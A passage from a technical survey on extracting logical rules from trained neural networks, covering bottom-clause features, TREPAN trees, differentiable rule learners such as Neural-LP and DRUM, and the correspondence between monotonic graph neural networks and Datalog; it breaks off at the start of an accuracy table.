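As a clause, M means that A has a married daughter, which is true of Ann for any B. But Ann and Bob's bottom clause contains `wife(C, B)` and not `wife(C, D)`, so comparing literals sets their M to 0. The network could then learn to output "yes" when A has a daughter and M is 0, and the extracted rule would again require an unmarried daughter. Grouping the literals therefore does not remove the problem that made the 2013 theorem fail.

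The order of the records still matters. Because Fay's single daughter Gina is listed before her married daughter Hana, the clause for Fay and Hana's husband yields the feature `mother(A, D), wife(D, B)`. A comparison of literals would treat this as different from `mother(A, C), wife(C, B)`.

Running each feature as a query on the records would solve both problems. The program would check whether any C makes the body of the clause true and record the result. The choice of variable letters would no longer matter, and each column would always match its clause. But each query is a small search that takes time, and BCP gets much of its speed from avoiding such searches.

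Bottom clauses also contain as much detail as the user's limits allow, which can make the features too specific. If the records list Carol as a nurse, `nurse(C)` joins the group of literals about her because they share the variable C. The feature then requires a daughter who is B's wife and a nurse, so it fails for a family in which the daughter is a teacher. Under the original BCP, `nurse(C)` would be a separate column that the network could learn to ignore.

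### TREPAN and the gambling data

In the March paper, França and colleagues were still planning to use TREPAN to extract relational rules about responsible gambling, where a project with BetBuddy gave them data and expert advice. In December 2015, França, Garcez and Zaverucha (2015) presented *Relational Knowledge Extraction from Neural Networks* as a talk at the NIPS workshop *Cognitive Computation*.

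Percy, Garcez and colleagues (2016) used neural networks to study harmful gambling in *The Need for Knowledge Extraction*. In a companion study, *Predicting Online Gambling Self-Exclusion*, Percy, França and colleagues (2016) tried to identify which of 845 online gamblers had used self-exclusion tools, which let people bar themselves from gambling.

The predictors in this line of work are trends in a person's own behaviour, such as the amounts wagered and the time spent gambling. All the columns in a row describe one gambler, so rules extracted from such a network are propositional, and TREPAN can handle them without modification. A relational rule would have to connect gamblers with one another or with other objects, for example by testing whether someone plays the same games as a person who has already self-excluded.

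### Writing an m-of-n test as clauses

TREPAN needs no change to run on columns such as L1 and L2, because to the algorithm they are ordinary true-or-false features. The work comes afterwards, in turning the tree into clauses. Add a third feature, which holds if A and B share an address:

`L3(A, B) ← lives_at(A, E), lives_at(B, E)`

Suppose the tree has a single test, 2-of-{L1, L2, L3}, and answers "yes" when it passes. There are three ways to pass, so the "yes" branch becomes three clauses:

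`yes(A, B) ← L1(A, B), L2(A, B)`

`yes(A, B) ← L1(A, B), L3(A, B)`

`yes(A, B) ← L2(A, B), L3(A, B)`

We can replace each feature with its definition. The second clause, for example, becomes

`yes(A, B) ← parent(A, C), wife(C, B), lives_at(A, E), lives_at(B, E)`

Each feature must keep its own letters for its local variables. If L3 also used C, the clause would require B's wife to be an address.

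The test fails when at least two of the three features are false, so the "no" branch also takes three clauses, starting with `no(A, B) ← ¬L1(A, B), ¬L2(A, B)`. L1 has to stay a separate predicate here because ¬L1(A, B) means that no C is both A's child and B's wife, and negating the individual literals doesn't express this.

Larger tests produce far more clauses. Passing a 5-of-10 test takes 252 clauses, and failing one takes 210, because at least six of the ten features must be false. A path that passes one such test and fails another therefore expands to 252 × 210 = 52,920 clauses. Helper predicates that count the true features one at a time would reduce a 5-of-10 test to fewer than 100 short clauses, but readers would have to work out that the clauses count true features.

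### Variables on the "no" branch

Trees can also test relations directly. Hendrik Blockeel and Luc De Raedt introduced first-order decision trees in 1998, in *Top-Down Induction of First-Order Logical Decision Trees*. Tests at different nodes of such a tree can share variables, but a variable that a test introduces may not appear on that test's "no" branch.

Suppose the root tests `mother(A, C)`, that is, whether A has a daughter C. A later test on the "yes" branch can check whether C is B's wife, but on the "no" branch there is no daughter, so a test on C would be meaningless.

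TREPAN doesn't enforce this restriction. On BCP's one-literal columns, it could test `mother(A, C)` at the root and `wife(C, B)` on the "no" branch, and the table may well contain examples that reach the second test and pass it. If Rita's sister Una is Tom's wife, the bottom clause for Rita and Tom can contain `sister(A, C)` and `wife(C, B)`. Rita and Tom then satisfy the path because C is Rita's sister, but the path never tests the `sister` column. If C is the same person throughout, the path means that Tom has a wife who isn't Rita's daughter. If the second C is a new variable, it means that Rita has no daughter and Tom has a wife. Neither reading mentions a sister, so neither explains why this pair satisfies the path.

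A failed test needs care even where its variables are legitimate. Say the tree asks `mother(A, C)`, gets "yes", then asks `wife(C, B)` and gets "no". The obvious translation of this path is `mother(A, C), ¬wife(C, B)`, which says that A has some daughter who isn't B's wife. That is true of Fay and Hana's husband, because Gina isn't his wife, and yet Fay is his mother-in-law. In a first-order tree, the second "no" means that none of A's daughters is B's wife. The correct translation needs a helper predicate:

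`no(A, B) ← mother(A, C), ¬has_daughter_married_to(A, B)`

`has_daughter_married_to(A, B) ← mother(A, D), wife(D, B)`

The helper predicate is L1 with `mother` in place of `parent`. Semi-propositionalised columns therefore avoid this difficulty entirely. All local variables stay inside the features, and the tree mentions only A and B, which the example supplies before the first test. So any feature can appear on any branch, and ¬L1 has the right meaning without further work.

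These columns also suit TREPAN's greedy search. In a first-order tree, a test such as `mother(A, C)` may be useful only because it introduces C for later tests, and a learner that ranks tests by information gain is likely to skip it. L1 contains the whole chain from A to B, so TREPAN can measure its usefulness without adding further tests.

The tradeoff is that two features cannot share a local variable, such as the one standing for a daughter. Suppose one feature tests whether A has a daughter who is B's wife, and another tests whether A has a daughter who is a nurse. A tree that uses both will accept a woman with two daughters, one married to B and the other a nurse. A first-order tree can test whether the daughter who is B's wife is also a nurse. TREPAN can do this only if some bottom clause has already put all three literals in a single column.

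### Invented inputs that no family could produce

TREPAN generates artificial inputs one feature at a time, which is riskier with relational columns. Craven saw fidelity fall on telephone data whose features were statistically dependent, and relational features are often logically dependent. For example, if A has a daughter who is B's wife, then A has a daughter, so a row with a 1 for the first feature and a 0 for the second describes a family that cannot exist.

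The effect on fidelity comes from how TREPAN draws its inputs, and a made-up example illustrates its size. Suppose A has a daughter in 50% of real pairs, and a daughter who is B's wife in 10%. If TREPAN draws the two features independently, then in 10% × 50% = 5% of its inputs A has no daughter and yet has a daughter who is B's wife, which is impossible. These are half of all the inputs in which A has a daughter who is B's wife.

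| Daughter who is B's wife | Daughter | Share of real pairs | Share of invented inputs | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 45% | no |
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 45% | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | no |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 5% | yes |

Training never determined the answer in the third row, because the network never saw such an input. It happens to be "no" here.

A fidelity score computed on invented inputs can't distinguish a tree with a perfect rule from one that always answers "no". The first tree answers "yes" whenever A has a daughter who is B's wife. It agrees with the network on every possible family, so its rule is sound and complete, but it scores only 95% on the invented inputs. The tree that always answers "no" also scores 95% on them, although it misses every mother-in-law and matches the network on only 90% of real pairs.

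Craven and Shavlik measured the fidelity of their finished trees on held-out real examples, which keeps this error out of the final score, but the invented inputs still shape the tree. At the node for women with a daughter who is B's wife, about half the invented inputs get the answer "no", so the node looks mixed and TREPAN splits it again, testing whether A has a daughter. The extra test doesn't make the rule wrong, but it uses one of a limited number of nodes and adds a redundant condition.

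Impossible rows quickly outnumber possible ones as the number of related features grows. If each of ten features implies the next, only 11 of the 1,024 combinations can occur. An extractor could check for implications between features and discard the rows that violate them. It would still accept rows that contradict facts about the world, such as one describing a man with two biological mothers, unless someone supplied those facts.

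Using real pairs as queries is simpler. The network supplies the labels, so any two people in the records can form a query, even if that pair was never a training example. Records of 1,000 people give about a million ordered pairs. Every row then has a combination of feature values that can occur, and drawing pairs at random preserves the dependencies between features.

These queries cover only the families in the records, while soundness concerns every possible dataset. An extractor could search more widely by inventing whole families, with people and facts about them, and computing the columns from those facts. The implications between features would then hold automatically. However, the extractor would need a model of which families are plausible, and its fidelity estimates would be only as good as that model.

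## Differentiable rule learners: reading clauses from trained weights

Clauses are hard to extract from an ordinary network because no single weight corresponds to a clause or a literal. In a differentiable rule learner, each weight belongs to a candidate rule, or to a relation at one position in a rule. Gradient descent adjusts these weights as in any other network. After training, a person can list the rules with the highest weights, although the network may not behave exactly as those rules do.

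### Choosing clauses from a template

Evans and Grefenstette describe differentiable ILP in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. It builds on an older form of ILP in which a program generates every clause that fits a template and gives each one an on/off switch. A solver then looks for a setting of the switches that fits every example, but a single mislabelled example can make this impossible. Differentiable ILP replaces the switches with weights between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can find the weights that fit the examples best.

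Suppose the learner has to define `mother_in_law(A, B)` from `mother` and `wife`, and the template allows two body literals and one extra variable, C. Each predicate's two arguments can be filled from A, B and C in nine ways, which gives 18 literals and 153 possible pairs. One pair is the body of the usual rule. Most of the others, such as `wife(A, A), mother(C, B)`, are useless.

Many definitions need two clauses, so the system has one weight for each pair of clauses, and the weights add up to 1. With 153 candidates for each clause, there are 153² = 23,409 weights. With ten predicates instead of two, there would be about 16 million. Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues consider the method impractical for all but the smallest tasks (*Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, 2021). Evans and Grefenstette also name memory as its main limitation, and they limit predicates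 to two arguments.

The network draws conclusions by forward chaining: it applies the clauses to the known facts, adds the results, and repeats. Take a graph with edges from a to b, b to c and c to a, and these two clauses:

`connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y)`

`connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Z), connected(Z, Y)`

Ordinary forward chaining finds the one-step connections in the first round, the two-step connections in the second and the three-step connections in the third. Differentiable ILP does the same with values between 0 and 1. In each round, it computes a new value for every possible fact:

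1. For each clause, multiply the values of the body literals. If several choices of Z are possible, use the highest product.
2. For each pair of clauses, take the higher of the two results.
3. Average the results over all pairs, using the trained weights.
4. Combine this average y with the fact's previous value x to get x + y − xy.

If the pair above has a weight of 0.9 and the other pairs derive nothing, the values develop as follows:

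| Round | connected(a, b) | connected(a, c) | connected(a, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.729 |

Every step is differentiable almost everywhere, so backpropagation can trace an error in the final values back to the weights. The network closely follows a single pair of clauses if nearly all the weight ends up on that pair. If the weight stays spread over several pairs, the heaviest pair describes only part of what the network computes.

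Unlike CILP++, differentiable ILP can learn recursive clauses. It can also invent helper predicates. For example, even numbers are easy to define in terms of "the next number" with a helper predicate for "the number after next". The system still performed reasonably well when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

### Relations as matrices

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, which avoids listing the clauses. It represents each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every object. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the relation holds between i and j, and 0 if it doesn't.

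Multiplying matrices chains the relations together. To find Bob's mother-in-law, start with a vector that has a 1 for Bob and a 0 for everyone else. Multiplying it by the matrix for `wife` moves the 1 to Carol, and multiplying the result by the matrix for `mother` moves it to Ann:

M_mother × M_wife × v_bob = v_ann

The multiplication adds up the results for every person who could be C, so the rule works for a new family once that family's matrices are supplied. It doesn't matter which variable letter Carol would have received in a bottom clause. If three people could be C, the result is 3, which is the number of ways the rule applies.

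The rules have to be chains, in which each literal shares a variable with the next. The obvious way to learn them is to give every possible chain a weight. But with 237 relations, there are over 13 million chains of length three. Neural-LP instead gives each relation a weight at each step, which takes only 3 × 237 = 711 weights. At every step it multiplies by a weighted mixture of all the relation matrices:

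(Σ a₁ₖMₖ) × (Σ a₂ₖMₖ) × (Σ a₃ₖMₖ)

A recurrent network generates these attention weights from the relation in the query. A second set of weights lets each step start from any earlier result, so the model can also learn shorter chains. The extractor recovers the rules by multiplying out the mixtures, and each chain's confidence is the product of the weights along it.

Yang and colleagues tested the model on objects absent from the training data. On data from the dictionary WordNet, it ranked the right answer in its top ten for 94.5% of queries. TransE, which learns a separate vector for each object, did so for 0.01%.

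A good ranking doesn't require good clauses. This was one of the rules with the highest confidence that Neural-LP learned for where people marry:

`marriage_location(C, A) ← nationality(C, B), contains(B, A)`

As a logical statement, the rule means that people marry in every place in their home country. It is still useful for ranking because it puts those places above places abroad.

### Why two rules bring others with them

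Assigning weights to steps instead of whole chains has a side effect. A sibling-in-law is either the sibling of someone's spouse or the spouse of someone's sibling:

`sibling_in_law(A, B) ← sibling(A, C), married(C, B)`

`sibling_in_law(A, B) ← married(A, C), sibling(C, B)`

To learn both rules, a two-step model needs some weight on `sibling` and some on `married` at each step. If all four weights are 0.5, the chains have these confidences:

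| | Then sibling | Then married |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling first | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Married first | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model has therefore also learned that the sibling of B's sibling and the spouse of B's spouse (normally B) are B's siblings-in-law.

Other weights don't solve the problem. Let s₁ and m₁ be the weights of `sibling` and `married` at the first step, and s₂ and m₂ their weights at the second. The correct chains have confidences s₁m₂ and m₁s₂, and the wrong ones have s₁s₂ and m₁m₂. Both pairs have the same product, s₁m₁s₂m₂, so one of the wrong chains must have at least as much confidence as the weaker correct one.

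Counting paths makes the errors worse. In a family with five children, any two share three other siblings. Three paths connect them, so they score 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 as siblings-in-law. A real sibling-in-law with one connecting path scores only 0.25.

In *DRUM*, Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result. If a model learns two chains of three relations that differ at every position, at least two other chains must have as much confidence as the weaker one. Neural-LP has more freedom with shorter rules because it links to earlier results, but the limit applies to rules of the maximum length. On family data, one of Neural-LP's top three rules for `son` was `son(B, A) ← brother(B, A)`. The researchers attribute this to the literal `brother`, which also appears in the top rule.

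DRUM uses several copies of the model, each with its own weights, and adds up their outputs. One copy can learn "sibling, then married" while another learns "married, then sibling", so neither needs to mix the two relations. A single copy can produce only a rank-one table of chain weights, in which every row is a multiple of the others, but the table that gives 0.5 to each correct chain and 0 to the wrong ones has rank two. DRUM also adds a relation that links every object to itself, which lets a copy skip a step and learn a shorter rule.

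Sadeghian and colleagues proved that one copy per rule is always enough, but used only three or four in their main experiments. On the family data, with chains of up to three relations, Neural-LP ranked the right answer first for 80% of queries. DRUM did so for 85% with one copy and 91% with four. Two computer science students read each system's rules in order of confidence until they found a wrong one. For `sister`, DRUM listed ten correct rules before its first mistake and Neural-LP listed three. For `father`, DRUM listed five and Neural-LP two, and for `uncle` both listed six.

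### Rules that don't match the model

Both models give each possible fact a score and predict the facts whose scores exceed a threshold. Adding up scores causes a mismatch with logic, as an example from Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, makes clear. Suppose a DRUM model has learned just one chain, with a confidence of 1:

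`diagnose(A, D) ← contact(A, C), diagnose(C, D)`

The prediction threshold is 1.5. Alice's score for flu is the number of her contacts who have flu, so the model diagnoses her only if at least two of them have it. If the extractor keeps only rules with a confidence above 1.5, it returns nothing and misses all of these diagnoses. If it uses a threshold of 0.9, it returns the clause above, which is unsound because it diagnoses Alice even when only one contact has flu.

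No other Datalog program would match the model either. Suppose a program diagnoses Alice when her contacts Bob and Carl have flu. Datalog can't require two variables to stand for different people, so the program would make the same diagnosis if Bob and Carl were one person, but the model would not. (This argument needs a contact whom the program doesn't mention by name, and one is always available.) *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) had already proved the same result for Neural-LP, that for some models no Datalog program is both sound and complete.

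Soundness alone is easy to guarantee for both systems, because the extractor only has to use a threshold at least as high as the prediction threshold. None of the weights is negative, so other evidence can't lower the score, and one match of a rule that passes this threshold is enough to make the model predict the fact.

The resulting rule sets usually miss most of the model's predictions. Tena Cucala and colleagues found that Neural-LP's rules often derived less than 3% of the facts the model predicted on data from the knowledge bases Freebase and NELL, and typically 5% to 30% on WordNet. For DRUM, Wang and colleagues found less than 7% on all twelve datasets they tested. In Neural-LP, the confidence of a chain of three relations can be the product of seven weights, which is only 0.008 if each weight is 0.5. Many predictions therefore depend on a large number of weak matches, none of which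 would pass the threshold alone.

Rules can also be hard to read off when training leaves a choice undecided. *GLIDR* (2025), which presents a learner whose rules are not limited to chains, compares several extraction methods and finds that none works best for every rule. One extracted rule for `niece` seemed to be a compromise between a rule about uncles and a rule about aunts.

### The price of an exact match

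Wang and colleagues extended Datalog so that its rules can count. In the flu example, the correct rule is

`diagnose(A, D) ← contact(A, C), diagnose(C, D), contact(A, E), diagnose(E, D), C ≠ E`

Their algorithm finds a sound and complete set of such rules for any DRUM model. It can stop counting a chain's matches once there are enough to pass the threshold, because further matches make no difference. But it also has to check combinations of match counts across chains, because their contributions add up. With only two relations, each usable in either direction, there are 4 chains of length one and 16 of length two. If the algorithm has to count up to one match for each chain of length one and up to two for each chain of length two, it has to check 2⁴ × 3¹⁶ combinations, or about 689 million, for each head predicate.

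A faster algorithm explains only the predictions on a given dataset. For each predicted fact, it finds every chain between the two objects, counts the matches and writes a single rule that requires them all. The algorithm took less than three minutes on every dataset. The rules are sound on all data, but on new data they may miss some of the model's predictions. They can also be very long, because each includes every relevant connection between its two objects, even those that contributed little.

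The researchers also changed DRUM so that simpler rules would describe it. SMDRUM takes the best match within each copy instead of summing the matches, but still sums across the copies. This removes the need to count, although extraction can still take exponential time. MMDRUM also takes the best result across the copies, so each prediction depends on a single chain. The chains whose confidence exceeds the prediction threshold form a sound and complete Datalog program. Extraction again took less than three minutes.

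The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true facts the model finds. The first three rows are averages over four versions of each dataset.

| Data | Neural-LP | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 50.8 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL | 57.5 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| WordNet | 23.3 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Family | 93.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

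MMDRUM scores ten points lower than DRUM on WordNet but only one point lower on Freebase, and it scores higher on the family data. Its lower score on NELL comes almost entirely from one of the four versions, where it scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. MMDRUM can't learn a rule that needs two separate connections between A and B, such as "A is a citizen of B if A was born in B and lives in B".

Tena Cucala and colleagues had made a similar change to Neural-LP in 2022, with little overall effect on its performance. However, these variants don't explain an existing model whose scores depend on counts. In the flu example, replacing the sum with a maximum would keep Alice's score at 1 no matter how many of her contacts were ill, and the model would never diagnose anyone. A user has to choose the simpler model before training.

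### Units that have to behave like "and"

Even hand-written rules can change meaning when they are turned into a network. *NeuralLog* (Guimarães and Santos Costa, 2021) describes a language in which the user writes the rules and training adjusts only the weights of chosen predicates. The network multiplies for "and" and adds for "or", so a fact that follows in two ways can score 2. Guimarães and Santos Costa acknowledge that the network and the logic program may not mean exactly the same thing.

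Logical neural networks restrict what training can do to a unit. Sen and colleagues used them to learn first-order rules. For inputs x and y between 0 and 1, an "and" unit computes

b − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The user decides what counts as true, say 0.7 or more, and what counts as false, here 0.3 or less. Training may then choose only values of b, w₁ and w₂ for which two true inputs give a true output and one false input is enough to make the output false. With b = 3.1 and both weights at 4, two inputs of 0.7 give exactly 0.7, while inputs of 1 and 0.3 give exactly 0.3. A CILP++ unit for "and" could switch on with only one of its two conditions present, which these constraints rule out.

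The user also supplies a template such as `R(A, B) ← P(A, C), Q(C, B)`, and further weights select the predicates for P and Q. When several people could be C, the network takes the highest value, so this part of the network doesn't count matches. But the constraints don't force the network to choose a single predicate. If the weights for P are split between `mother` and `father`, the reader still has to decide whether the rule is about mothers, fathers or parents. Sen and colleagues replaced the usual attention weights with a different selection unit partly because attention tends to spread over too many predicates. On standard knowledge bases, their rules achieved a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer) 4% to 16% higher than the best previous rule-based results.

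### Learning rules or extracting them

In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022), Gao and colleagues trained a differentiable learner on first-order data in propositional form. Each row of the trained matrix represents a rule, and its entries are weights for possible body literals. Suppose one row has weights of 0.5 for `mother(A, C)`, 0.4 for `wife(C, B)` and 0.1 for `nurse(C)`. A cut-off of 0.05 keeps all three literals, 0.2 keeps the two that form the body of the mother-in-law rule, and 0.45 keeps only `mother(A, C)`.

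The extractor tries every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and discards the resulting rules whose precision on the data is too low. A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying its body that also satisfy its head. Suppose the records contain 20 people and Ann is the only mother, with one daughter and one son-in-law. The rule `mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C)` then implies that Ann is the mother-in-law of all 20 people, which is true of only one, so its precision is 5%. This test is called a "soundness filter", but it compares the rules with the recorded facts, not with the network's predictions, so a rule can pass even if the network doesn't follow it.

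This makes sense if the rules will replace the network, but not if they are meant to explain it. A false rule such as `son(B, A) ← brother(B, A)` is worth keeping in an explanation if the model follows it. The students who rated DRUM's rules judged whether the rules were true of families, so their ratings measure how well DRUM learned rather than how faithfully the rules describe the model.

All these systems can reasonably be treated as rule learners, because their designers fix the possible rules before training. But the results on counting show that a model with readable weights can still behave differently from its listed rules, so anyone who wants to know what a trained DRUM model does still has an extraction problem. For MMDRUM, the distinction between rule learning and rule extraction has no practical effect, because the model and its rules always give the same answers.

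### Circuits with two separate proofs

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) treat extraction and learning as separate steps and prove a result for each. Their system, Neural NP4G, learns circuits of numerical units whose connections are switched on or off by gates. Built-in operators let a circuit check, for example, whether some neighbour of an object has a property, or whether a third object connects A to B. Later circuits can use a finished circuit as if it were a new relation.

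The first proof shows that a circuit computes a particular formula. The extractor divides all possible inputs into logical cases and calculates a range that must contain the circuit's output in each case. One circuit had to recognise people with a father in the records. Its output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A positive output means "yes", so the circuit computes "there is some Y who is the father of X". The cases cover families of every finite size, which makes the formula sound and complete. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover hardware rounding errors.

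The second proof shows that the formula is equivalent to the rule the circuit was supposed to learn. Hara and Watanabe attempted each of 14 tasks ten times, with a different random seed each time, and counted an attempt as successful only if both proofs succeeded.

| Task | Successful attempts out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Has a father; has a sister; parent; next to a red node; reachable within 2 edges; reachable within 4 edges | 10 each |
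| Grandparent; exactly one outgoing edge | 9 each |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 8 |
| Uncle | 4 |
| Maternal great-uncle; reachable within 6 edges | 2 each |
| Sister; brother | 1 each |

Of 100 attempts at the ten main tasks, 74 succeeded, as did 22 of 40 at the four supporting ones. The first successful circuit for each task went into a single library covering all 14. Reusing circuits made a large difference to the success rates. Only one attempt at `sister` succeeded, but all ten attempts at "has a sister" could use that circuit, and they all succeeded.

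The first successful circuit for reachability within six edges computes this formula:

Reach₄(x, y) ∨ ∃z [Reach₂(x, z) ∧ Reach₄(z, y)]

In words, y is reachable from x within four edges, or some z is reachable from x within two edges and y is reachable from z within four. The target rule reversed the order, with up to four edges first and then up to two. Hara and Watanabe proved that the two rules are equivalent on every finite graph of the kind they studied. A path of five or six edges can be split after its second edge or its fourth, and any path that returns to an earlier node can be shortened.

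Proof also revealed errors that testing had missed. Twelve circuits made no mistakes on the validation and test data but didn't pass the second proof. Two of them, for counting outgoing edges, require at least one node that isn't red, so they fail on a graph in which every node is red. The researchers found this only by reading the formulas and constructing such a graph.

The second proof needs the target rule, which someone wouldn't have if they were extracting rules to find out what a network has learned. In a smaller experiment on two tasks, Hara and Watanabe replaced the full check with one that tested only some properties of the target. When they used feedback from this check during training, all 20 circuits passed it, but 12 were wrong.

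The first proof doesn't depend on the target. Of the 44 unsuccessful attempts, 26 still produced a formula for the circuit, and failed only because the checker couldn't compare it with the target. Such formulas may need a lot of simplification before anyone can read them. The one for "next to a red node" was originally 355,428 characters long.

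## Graph neural networks and provably sound Datalog rules

A graph neural network (GNN) is a general-purpose network for data about objects and the links between them, used to recommend products and predict the properties of molecules. Unlike a differentiable rule learner, it has no weights that stand for candidate rules or relations. Since 2022, however, researchers based mainly at the University of Oxford have worked out, for several kinds of GNN, which first-order rules a trained network's predictions are certain to satisfy.

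### From facts to a graph and back

Take McCarthy's butler's pantry, the room between the kitchen and the dining room. The records of a house might contain these facts:

`kitchen(r1)`, `dining_room(r2)`, `next_to(r3, r1)`, `next_to(r3, r2)`

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, describe the simplest way to turn such facts into a graph, which they call the canonical encoding:

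- Each object becomes a node.
- Each fact about two objects becomes an edge from the first to the second, with a different colour for each relation.
- Each fact about one object becomes a 1 in that node's vector, which has one position for every one-place predicate. The other positions are 0.

Each room's vector has positions for `kitchen`, `dining_room` and `pantry`. Room r1 has (1, 0, 0), r2 has (0, 1, 0) and r3 has (0, 0, 0).

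Each layer of the network then computes a new vector for every node v:

new v = σ(A·v + Σ B_c·agg(vectors of v's neighbours along edges of colour c) + b)

The sum runs over the colours. A and the B_c are matrices of trained weights, and b is a vector of trained biases. agg combines the neighbours' vectors position by position, usually by taking the maximum, sum or mean. σ is a fixed function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. After the last layer, every value that reaches a threshold becomes 1 and the rest become 0. Decoding reverses the encoding, so a 1 in the third position of r3's final vector means the output contains `pantry(r3)`.

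Every node uses the same matrices, so a network trained on one house can run on another with any number of rooms. This avoids the fixed size that Shavlik saw as an obstacle to first-order rules, and is one answer to McCarthy's question about identifying every room in a house.

A GNN is therefore a function from datasets to datasets, and so is the consequence operator T_P of a Datalog program. The network and the program are equivalent if the two functions give the same output for every dataset, which makes the program both sound and complete. The comparison covers one round of applying the rules. A two-layer GNN uses information from at most two edges away, so it can't compute a recursive relation such as "ancestor" in one pass.

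The canonical encoding can't predict new links because the network changes only the vectors, not the edges. To make link prediction possible, *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) adds a node for each pair of objects that occur together in some fact. The pair (Ann, Carol), for example, has its own vector, with a position for each relation, such as `mother` or `wife`. Edges in four fixed colours connect each pair to its first member, to its second member and to the reversed pair, and connect the two members to each other.

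### Which formulas a GNN can express

In 2020, Barceló and colleagues compared GNNs with first-order logic, treating each network as a yes-or-no classifier of nodes. They proved that GNNs can express every formula of graded modal logic. Such a formula describes a node by its labels and by how many of its neighbours satisfy simpler formulas, as in "at least two neighbours are kitchens with no bedroom next door". Some GNNs compute classifiers that first-order logic can't express, but whenever first-order logic can express a GNN's classifier, graded modal logic can too.

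In *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2026) found a condition that rules out those cases. A GNN is bounded if its aggregation ignores copies of the same vector beyond some number k. With k = 2, ten identical neighbours have the same effect as two. Bounded GNNs correspond exactly to graded modal logic. If k = 1, as when the network takes the largest value, they correspond to basic modal logic, which cannot count.

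Each layer of a bounded GNN can produce only finitely many vectors, so a finite formula can describe each case. The number of possible vectors can still be enormous. If s vectors are possible before a layer, up to s × (k + 1)^s are possible after it. With two labels and k = 1, there are 4 possible input vectors, up to 64 after one layer, and up to about 10²¹ after two.

These formulas can contain negation, which Datalog rules cannot. To get Datalog, the researchers had to restrict the weights.

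### Why non-negative weights give Datalog rules

For example, a one-layer network might score a room for `pantry` by adding the aggregated values for `kitchen` and `dining_room`, each with a weight of 1. In the table below, a kitchen-diner is one room with both labels, and a corridor has neither.

| Rooms next door | Score with largest value | Score with sum | Score with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, dining room | 2 | 2 | 1 |
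| Kitchen-diner | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Kitchen, dining room, corridor | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Two kitchens | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the network takes the largest value (max aggregation) and the threshold is 2. It then outputs `pantry` in the first three cases and not in the fourth, exactly like this rule:

`pantry(X) ← next_to(X, Y), kitchen(Y), next_to(X, Z), dining_room(Z)`

The match depends on two properties of the network. First, new facts never remove a prediction. A new fact can turn a 0 into a 1 or add a neighbour, and neither change can lower a score when the weights are non-negative. Second, merging two objects never removes a prediction. If the kitchen and the dining room turn out to be the same room, the largest values stay the same. Datalog rules have both properties because an extra fact can't stop a rule from applying, and the variables Y and Z can stand for the same room.

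In 2022, Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that every GNN with max aggregation, non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions has these properties, regardless of its number of layers. They call such a GNN monotonic. Its biases may be negative.

We can then check a rule by running the network once. We replace each variable with a different new constant, give the network the body of the rule as its entire dataset, and see whether the output contains the head. For the pantry rule, the dataset is `next_to(x, y)`, `kitchen(y)`, `next_to(x, z)` and `dining_room(z)`. The score for x is 2, so the rule is sound. Any dataset in which the body holds contains a copy of these four facts, perhaps with some objects merged and other facts added, and we have just seen that neither difference can lower the score. If we drop `dining_room(z)` from the body, the score is 1, so the shorter rule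 is unsound, and the three remaining facts are a counterexample.

A complete program requires a finite list of rules to check. In a network with max aggregation, each position in the aggregated vector gets its value from one neighbour, so the number of neighbours that matter depends on the length of the vectors and not on the data. The number of layers limits how far away those neighbours can be. Every prediction therefore has a tree-shaped explanation of limited size, rooted at the object. The extractor can list all rules of this shape, test each one, and keep those that pass. The resulting program derives exactly the facts that the network predicts, on every dataset.

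### The mother-in-law rule is out of reach

The tree shape excludes some familiar rules. For a head such as `mother_in_law(A, B)`, a rule may state conditions on A, conditions on B, and direct links between A and B, but the conditions on A and on B can't share any other variable. The mother-in-law rule needs C in both sets of conditions. If the records show only that Ann is Carol's mother and Carol is Bob's wife, the graph has no node for the pair (Ann, Bob), so no network of this kind can derive `mother_in_law(Ann, Bob)`, as the rule requires. Neural-LP and DRUM can learn the rule easily because it is a chain.

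A different encoding could help. If each pair of people had a node, and (Ann, Bob) were connected to (Ann, Carol) because Carol is Bob's wife, a single layer could check whether Ann is Carol's mother. But the number of nodes would grow with the square of the number of people. In the 2023 paper, Tena Cucala and colleagues argue that the extra power of such schemes comes from the encoding, not the GNN, and they show how to write several encodings as rules.

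### Accuracy of the monotonic networks

The 2022 experiments used twelve datasets, four each from Freebase, NELL and WordNet. Each system had to tell missing facts from an equal number of randomly chosen false ones, and the test data involved objects that were absent from training. The researchers compared their networks with DRUM and with AnyBURL, which searches the data for rules directly and trains no network. These are average accuracies over the four versions of each dataset:

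| Data | AnyBURL | DRUM | Monotonic GNN |
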